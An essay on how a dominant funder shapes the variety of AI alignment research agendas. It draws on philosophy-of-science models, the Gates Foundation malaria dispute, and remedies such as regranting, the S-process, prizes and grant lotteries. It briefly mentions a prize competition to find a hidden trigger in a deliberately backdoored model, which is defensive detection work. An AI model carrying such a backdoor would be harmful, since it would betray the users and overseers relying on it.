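The area starred in the funder's call ended up with 25% more papers than it would have had if it had grown as fast as the other area. The call is a plausible cause only if the two areas were growing at similar rates before it. Otherwise, the funder may have starred an area that was already growing faster.

The study could look for a signal effect among researchers who could not have applied for a grant, such as employees of AI companies. If more of them moved to a starred area soon after the call, before its grantees had published anything, the grantees' results could not explain the move. A breakthrough in that area just before the call still might explain it, so the comparison needs several calls from different years.

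Grants that are not publicly disclosed could help separate the effects of money and publicity. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees in a period ending in April 2023 asked not to appear in public reports. The fund could compare how many newcomers joined these grantees' agendas with how many joined the agendas of publicly named grantees. It would have to account for why some grantees wanted privacy, since those reasons might also affect how many people joined their agendas.

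A sudden loss of funding unrelated to the quality of the research would be even more useful for testing whether researchers follow the money. After FTX's bankruptcy, for example, recipients paid shortly before 11 August 2022 had a better chance of keeping their money than those paid later. FTX's fund had chosen both groups, so any later difference in their research would mostly reflect the money rather than the fund's approval. But few alignment groups were paid close to the cutoff, and some of those allowed to keep their money were afraid to spend it.

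Rejected applicants would make a larger comparison group. The small programme grantmaking.ai funded 33 projects and left unfunded at least 58 others that a reviewer had endorsed. If 80% of the funded group and 60% of the unfunded group were still working on their original agendas a year later, the difference would be just over two standard errors, so a study would probably miss a smaller effect. The Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants at a 37.4% acceptance rate, which implies about 550 rejections. With that many applicants, a study could detect a difference of about six percentage points. The fund would need to share its scores so that researchers could compare applicants of similar quality.

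Much of the other data is already public. Anyone can download Trace's grants, although Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels. The labels cover only broad causes, so researchers would still have to sort the grants by agenda. Manifund also found that Trace lists only 9% of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million as individual grants.

Coefficient's grant lists also change after publication. The 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, probably because Coefficient had moved some grants to another year or fund. A study of timing would therefore need archived copies of the lists.

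The conference project has published its classifications of individual papers, including whether each one acknowledges a funder. The citation-based collection also records authors and years, so researchers could use it to track when people entered an agenda. But they would need funders' private records to compare those people with rejected grant applicants.

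## How a dominant funder affects the range of agendas

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the field's grant money in 2025, so an agenda it doesn't like may struggle to survive. How much this matters depends on what a field gains by pursuing several agendas at once. Philosophers of science have studied this with simple models, mostly of communities where researchers compare rival theories or methods.

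### Why some researchers should pursue the less likely theory

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that a community can do better if some of its members work on a theory they think is probably wrong. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is right, and the first has a 70% chance. Ten researchers are available, and each of those working on the right theory has a 40% chance of proving it. If *a* researchers work on the first theory and *b* on the second, then:

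P(success) = 0.7 × (1 − 0.6^*a*) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6^*b*)

If each researcher picks the likelier theory, all ten work on the first and the community has a 70% chance of success. If six work on the first and four on the second, the chance is 93%. The seventh researcher on the first theory adds very little, while the first few on the second give the community a chance to succeed if the first theory is wrong.

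Kitcher also saw that a desire for credit can help. If all ten researchers work on the first theory, each has about a 7% chance of getting the credit, but one who switched would have a 12% chance. A second researcher would also gain by switching, but a third would not, so the group settles at eight and two, with an 88% chance of success.

A dominant funder can prevent researchers from spreading across theories, because they can't easily switch to a theory that nobody will pay them to study. It can also improve on the split researchers would reach on their own, for example by paying for six to work on one theory and four on another. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions may matter a great deal to how researchers divide their work, and that researchers can't always move between methods easily, so a funder may have to plan the split when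 it trains and recruits people.

The split also protects the community from the funder's mistakes. If the funder has the odds backwards and the second theory has the 70% chance, putting all ten researchers on the first theory succeeds 30% of the time, while splitting them six and four still succeeds 90% of the time.

Alignment agendas are not usually rivals in this strict sense. Variety is less valuable than in the example if two agendas could both work, and more valuable if a safe system would need results from both.

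### When early results end the search

In Kitcher's problem the odds are fixed. Zollman (2007) studied researchers who learn as they go and found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

In the simulation, researchers choose between an established method that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is better or worse. In each round, every researcher uses the method they currently prefer 1,000 times, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Anyone who comes to think the new method is worse stops using it. If everyone stops using it, nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

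When all the researchers see each other's results, one unlucky run can lead the whole group to abandon the new method. When they form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, some usually keep testing the method longer. Researchers in a ring take longer to agree but are more often right.

Research on stomach ulcers may have gone wrong in this way. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 biopsies found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren observed the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was the main cause of ulcers.

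The benefit of knowing less depends on the model's settings. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran the model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With six researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it was effectively zero at 53%. Larger batches of data also reduced it. The advantage shrinks because both changes make misleading results rarer. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. That is 16 times the 0.1-point difference in Zollman's version, where misleading results are very common, but only about half the three-point difference at 53%.

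Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, the researchers are few and the data are scarce, and that a real community can seldom tell whether it is in that situation. They consider reducing communication poor advice in general. They do think one finding applies more widely, that a community needs a variety of views for a while before it settles on one.

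Alignment probably meets the first and third conditions, since many agendas produce little decisive evidence. The field has hundreds of researchers, but some agendas have only a handful. A funder can keep those agendas going by paying a few people to continue after an early disappointment, without asking anyone to hide results. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2016, when it funded MIRI despite its own advisers' doubts about agent foundations. A little over a year later, it had received an enthusiastic review that led to a much larger grant.

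### Choosing projects by judgement or by lot

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder, which the models of Kitcher and Zollman lack. It represents a research topic as a landscape on a square grid, where each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and the height of a square is the value of the result. A grid of 150 by 150 squares has about 112 researchers, who hold grants of two to seven years. A researcher who finishes a project tries to move to the highest neighbouring square, but must compete with newcomers for another grant. About one candidate in five succeeds.

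The simulation compares several ways of choosing:

- **Perfect knowledge.** The funder picks the most valuable projects on the whole grid. No real funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- **Peer judgement.** The funder picks the best projects it can see, which are those within two squares of a present or past project.
- **Lottery.** The funder picks candidates at random.
- **Past recipients.** Everyone who already has money keeps it, and no newcomer gets any.
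- **Half and half.** The funder spends half the money by peer judgement and gives the other half by lot to projects it can't see. Avin calls this triage.

The landscape changes as research proceeds. A finished project has no value left. A major discovery makes similar projects less novel and opens a new area elsewhere on the grid.

After 50 simulated years on large grids, the lottery and the half-and-half method produced considerably more value than peer judgement. Under peer judgement, people kept searching near earlier successes, where less and less was left to find. When the simulation included all three kinds of change, the lottery did about as well as selection with perfect knowledge.

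These results depend on how far reviewers can see. Avin set this distance at two squares, partly because reviewers' scores in an experiment dropped steeply for proposals with more than 70% new terms. Peer judgement improves when reviewers can assess less familiar projects, but the half-and-half method still did better when they could see four or five squares away.

Some of the model's other assumptions favour the lottery. Its researchers are all equally able and don't improve with experience, so a random draw can't pass over a more talented one. Avin says the results don't extend to funders who choose people rather than projects, as alignment funders often do. In the model, reviewers also judge familiar projects perfectly and unfamiliar ones not at all. Each result is an average of only five runs, and Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

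Every version of the simulation has one funder, and only the way it chooses what to fund varies. Several funders who relied on the same reviewers would leave the same squares unexplored.

### How selection changes a field without changing minds

A funder can narrow the range of agendas in a field without changing any researcher's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses heart medicine as its main example.

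Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so it seemed plausible that drugs that suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could be dangerous and that most patients needed no treatment. His group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the drugs made heartbeats regular, which takes days or weeks.

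Drug companies funded the faster studies. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept using the faster measure published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the standard. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

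Morganroth already held the same views before the companies paid him. The companies could choose among honest researchers who already disagreed with one another, so they didn't need to corrupt anyone.

Holman and Bruner then built this into a version of Zollman's model. Twenty researchers test a treatment that is slightly worse than no treatment. Their methods differ, so the treatment looks better to some than to others. A company funds the researchers whose methods make the treatment look good, which lets them run more trials. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher. Newcomers are most likely to copy the most productive researchers.

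Suppose each of 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round, and five of them use methods that favor the company. Those five will train 25% of the newcomers. If the company pays each of them to run another 100 trials, their share rises to 44%, although no researcher has changed their mind. In the simulations, more company money made the community less likely to reach the right answer. The money had no such effect when all researchers used the same methods, because the company then had no reason to prefer some over others.

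A second, independent funder made matters worse if it supported the most productive researchers, since the company's money had helped make them productive. It helped only if it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

An alignment funder that prefers quick results could select for researchers whose agendas produce them, even though it has no commercial interest in the findings. If it renews grants to groups that publish several papers a year, those groups will have more places for students than a group that needs five years to prove one theorem. Newcomers tend to learn an agenda from a mentor, so the gap in the number of researchers would grow. Other funders would widen it further if they treated the papers as evidence of merit independent of the first funder's grants. They could narrow it by asking how much each group had produced per dollar.

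### The malaria chief's memo

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who led the World Health Organization's work on malaria, sent a memo to his director general, Margaret Chan, complaining that the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, by increasingly dominating malaria research, could stifle the diversity of scientists' views and take over the organisation's role in making policy. The New York Times obtained the memo and reported its contents in February 2008 (McNeil, 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*).

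The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year, and drug companies had largely abandoned the field. Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial but objected to what came with it.

His first complaint was that independent reviewers for research proposals were becoming hard to find. Many leading malaria scientists, he wrote, now belonged to a "cartel" whose members' funding was linked, so they all had an interest in protecting one another's work. He also wrote that the foundation made its decisions in a closed process and answered to nobody else for them.

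Kochi also complained that the foundation wanted its favoured research to determine health policy. His example was giving babies an older malaria drug at their routine vaccinations, at two, three and nine months. Early studies found that this reduced malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare, deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. Kochi wrote that the case for recommending the treatment had become less and less clear, and that the foundation and scientists it funded had met his organisation's objections with "intense and aggressive opposition".

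Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed. He said the foundation didn't second-guess the scientists it supported or hold them captive, and that it encouraged a lot of outside review. He didn't know the details of the dispute over the treatment for babies, but said researchers often differ about what results mean for policy. Chan's spokeswoman described the memo as one department's view. She said the committees that set the organisation's policies included scientists without Gates money.

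Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was right and described groupthink in policy groups that the foundation financed, though he blamed scientists' fear of one foundation official more than fear of the foundation itself. The Economist's correspondent defended the foundation, arguing that it competed with other large donors and was rich enough to support many kinds of work, according to Foreign Policy Blogs' *Economist Prefers Gates to UN Monopoly* (2008).

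Bill Gates had made a similar point in an October 2007 speech, before the memo became public. He said there were more scientific approaches to a malaria vaccine than ever before (Gates Foundation, *Malaria Forum*, 2007).

Both sides could be right, because one was considering the variety of research and the other the number of independent critics. A foundation that funds ten vaccine projects in a field that used to have two has made the research more varied. If it also pays nearly everyone qualified to review those projects, it has reduced the number of independent critics.

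The Gates Foundation's goals affected which projects it favoured. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, the foundation strongly emphasized a vaccine that would stop people from infecting mosquitoes but would not protect the vaccinated person, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*. Such a vaccine makes most sense to someone who believes eradication is possible.

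Researchers later disagreed about how concentrated the foundation's money was. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s grant-making programme for global health*, counted 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion from 1998 to 2007 and found that 20 organisations shared 65% of the money. Scientists with large malaria awards from the foundation replied in a letter to The Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, that the analysis ignored money the 20 organisations had passed on to others, which they considered a serious flaw. The signatories were well placed to know about these transfers, but they were also defending the foundation that paid for their work, which is the difficulty Kochi had described.

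Kochi's memo gives one side of a dispute, and he was known for offending donors. It doesn't list any malaria research that stopped because the foundation disliked it. But his complaint about reviewers applies to alignment too. Coefficient paid for Arb Research's 2025 review of the field's agendas, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which has criticised AI safety for being insular.

### The dispute in alignment

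John Wentworth wrote in 2023 that alignment research was short of money. He also argues that the field rewards tractable work over work on the hard problem. Holman and Bruner's model suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it. A researcher who works on the hard problem may have no results after three years, while one who picks an easier question can publish, get a grant renewed and take on students, who then learn to pick easier questions too.

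The best defence of the funders is that they can't pay for work that nobody proposes. Peter Favaloro's team at Open Philanthropy looked for technical projects it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent ones ready to start. Supporters of Wentworth's view can answer that researchers don't write proposals they think no one is likely to fund, so past grants may have caused the shortage. A funder could test this by inviting proposals on the hard problem and promising to spend a fixed sum on them. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call invited such work but held it to a higher standard than other topics, so it was a poor test of what researchers would propose.

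Other critics worry more about a shared outlook than about difficulty. Many people enter AI safety through the same career programmes, read the same web forums, rely on the same forecasts and compete for the same prizes, often with money from the same donors. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, and says research is concentrated in a few clusters rather than spread across more approaches. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

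Some funders have deliberately supported unusual work. Open Philanthropy cited MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard methods as one reason for its first grant to the organization, and the UK's Alignment Project chose areas it thought the community underrated. Resolution has used Coefficient's money to recruit an agent foundations team. Unpopular agendas can therefore get funding, but a field could still be too narrow if such grants are rare. The number of interpretability papers grew at about the same rate as AI safety papers in general, and companies paid for much of the work, so it is hard to credit or blame grantmakers for interpretability's popularity.

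A third concern is money from AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An essay quoted in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* put the value of these pledges at $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time. This was nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. Critics fear that groups which evaluate Anthropic's models, or advise governments on how to regulate the company, will come to depend on people whose wealth rises with its share price. Even if the donors demand nothing, but sincerely prefer evaluations that help companies release models safely over campaigns to stop the releases, the groups doing evaluations will grow faster than those campaigning.

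In the donors' defence, people who build frontier models may know better than most which safety research is useful, and variety adds little if the funder already knows what works. Suppose, in the two-theory example, that the funder is rightly 95% sure of the first theory. The best split then puts eight researchers on the first theory and two on the second, but this raises the chance of success only to 97%, from 94% with all ten on the first. Exploring also takes time, and a donor who expects transformative AI within a few years may not want to wait.

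This defence is weak for agendas that nobody can test until superintelligent systems exist, because 95% confidence in any of them would be hard to justify. The donors' technical knowledge is also no reason to trust their judgment on whether their own company needs stricter rules.

### Spreading the decisions

Several remedies would reduce the field's dependence on one funder's judgement. They change different parts of what a grant tells onlookers.

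| Remedy | What changes for onlookers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent funders | They see more than one judgement of an agenda | Bad agendas find a backer more often |
| Regranting | They see one named person's judgement | Grants follow personal networks |
| S-process | They can see where evaluators disagreed | Evaluators' time |
| Prizes after the fact | They see a judgement of results, not plans | Researchers have to pay for the work first |
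| Partial lottery | A missing grant is weaker evidence | The funder ignores some of what it knows |

If a funder backs 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones, 30% of good agendas go unfunded when it is the only funder. With three such funders who judge every agenda independently, only 3% of good agendas go unfunded, but 66% of bad ones get funding from at least one funder. If the three funders share advisers who are right 75% of the time, as in the earlier example, 18% of good agendas still go unfunded.

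In a field like this, an onlooker who knows that all three funders examined an agenda and only one backed it should be 30% confident that the agenda is good. The grant allows the research to continue, but it shouldn't persuade anyone else to work on it.

Regranting spreads funding decisions among individuals. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, about 0.5% of Coefficient's total. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows a few good opportunities that a central office would miss. In 2023, for example, Joel Becker gave Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, $7,200 for five weeks of his time. Long had ideas for experiments at leading AI companies but was unsure whether to ask them for a desk and access to their models. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more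 than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's models at the company's request.

Regranting also gives critics of a popular agenda some money to direct. Hendrycks used $190,000 of regranting money for a test of whether models have dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, which became a standard test in research on making models forget such knowledge. But Manifund chose examples like this because they had turned out well, and it has run no trial comparing regrantors with professionals given the same budget. It also says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and it now wants such people to fund part of their budgets themselves. That would add more people judging grants independently, but it would also make the field more dependent on wealth from AI companies.

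The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process combines several evaluators' judgements without requiring them to agree:

1. Each evaluator estimates, for every application, how much good the next dollar would do. The estimate usually falls as the project receives more.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. A program simulates giving each evaluator a budget. It spends the money in small steps, each time on the project where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
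4. The funders decide how much weight to give each evaluator, look at the resulting grants and can adjust them before they pay.

Suppose three evaluators have $300,000 to spend. All three rate a conventional project 6 out of 10. One rates an unusual project 10, and the other two rate it 0. A funder that ranks projects by average score would give everything to the conventional project, which averages 6 while the unusual one averages 3.3. If each evaluator directs a third of the money instead, the unusual project gets $100,000.

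The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amount from each evaluation track, so readers can see when a grant came from one enthusiastic track. Compared with a grant that several tracks supported, such a grant is weaker evidence that the field as a whole should take up the agenda and stronger evidence that informed people disagree about it. One enthusiastic member could also have produced a grant from Open Philanthropy's committee, because it averaged the amounts its members proposed, but the committee published only the average, so readers could not see when this happened.

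During the discussion in the second step, evaluators can correct each other's factual mistakes, but a persuasive colleague can also talk them out of a useful minority view. Lightcone Commons extends this sharing by letting funders read the evaluations before they commit money. This saves funders from repeating the same work, but it also makes their later decisions less independent.

### Judging later, or by lot

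A prize lets a funder pay for work after it is done. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney thinks prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed and a solution is easy to check. Hardware that would restrict a data centre to running existing models rather than training new ones is a promising subject, because a funder can specify in detail what the device must do. Interpretability also has some suitable problems. In one small competition with a $50,000 prize, contestants had to find the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had tampered with.

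Delaney is pessimistic about writing precise winning conditions for a prize covering alignment as a whole, because people would aim at the conditions rather than their purpose. A panel of experts could judge instead, but contestants might then try to guess what the panel likes. Prizes also give teams a reason to hide early results, so several teams waste time on the same dead end. Someone also has to pay for each attempt. If an attempt costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of winning $1 million, a researcher breaks even on average but loses the $100,000 nine times out of ten. Smaller prizes for partial results and instructive failures would reduce both the secrecy and the financial risk, as would combining prizes with ordinary grants.

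The main drawback of prizes for the range of agendas is that they favor easily checked problems, which are often tractable ones, so a field funded largely by prizes could neglect Wentworth's hard problem even more. To avoid this, one of Delaney's readers suggested having ten successive annual juries each award $10 million to whoever had done the most to make a given year go well. Covering ten years of work this way would cost $1 billion. Later juries could reward research that earlier ones had overlooked, though the researcher might have needed the money a decade earlier.

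A funder could also pay for work now based on a prediction of how someone will judge it later. For example, it could ask forecasters which proposals a particular sceptic of mainstream alignment research would praise in five years. The funder could then use the sceptic's judgement to direct money without taking much of the sceptic's time. But the forecasters would wait years to learn whether they predict well, unless they first practised on finished research.

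Partial lotteries are the only one of these remedies that public science funders have adopted specifically to encourage unusual ideas. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes three programmes that choose some winners at random: the Explorer Grants that New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013, another New Zealand programme for technology, and the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants, whose rules changed in 2017. Funders in several other countries have since followed. Reviewers normally remove weak proposals first, and the funder then draws lots among the rest. These funders' experience shows that a lottery is practical, but showing that it finds better research would require comparing its winners with the projects reviewers would have chosen.

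When a funder chooses by lottery among the proposals it has approved, the lack of a grant is weaker evidence against a proposal, because the funder also turns down some work it liked. A shortage of money has the same effect. If the funder publishes the names of approved applicants who lost the draw, onlookers should rate them as highly as the winners, and another funder can support them. The drawback is that reviewers may have known which approved proposals were best, and a lottery doesn't use that knowledge.

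Awarding grants by lottery among approved applicants would also produce evidence that the alignment field lacks about how grants affect researchers. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so a funder could follow both groups for several years and compare how many people in each kept their agendas. The funder could also randomly select half of the losers and publish only their names as approved. If more researchers joined the agendas of the published half, or more donors funded them, the difference would be due to the funder's opinion, since neither half received its money.
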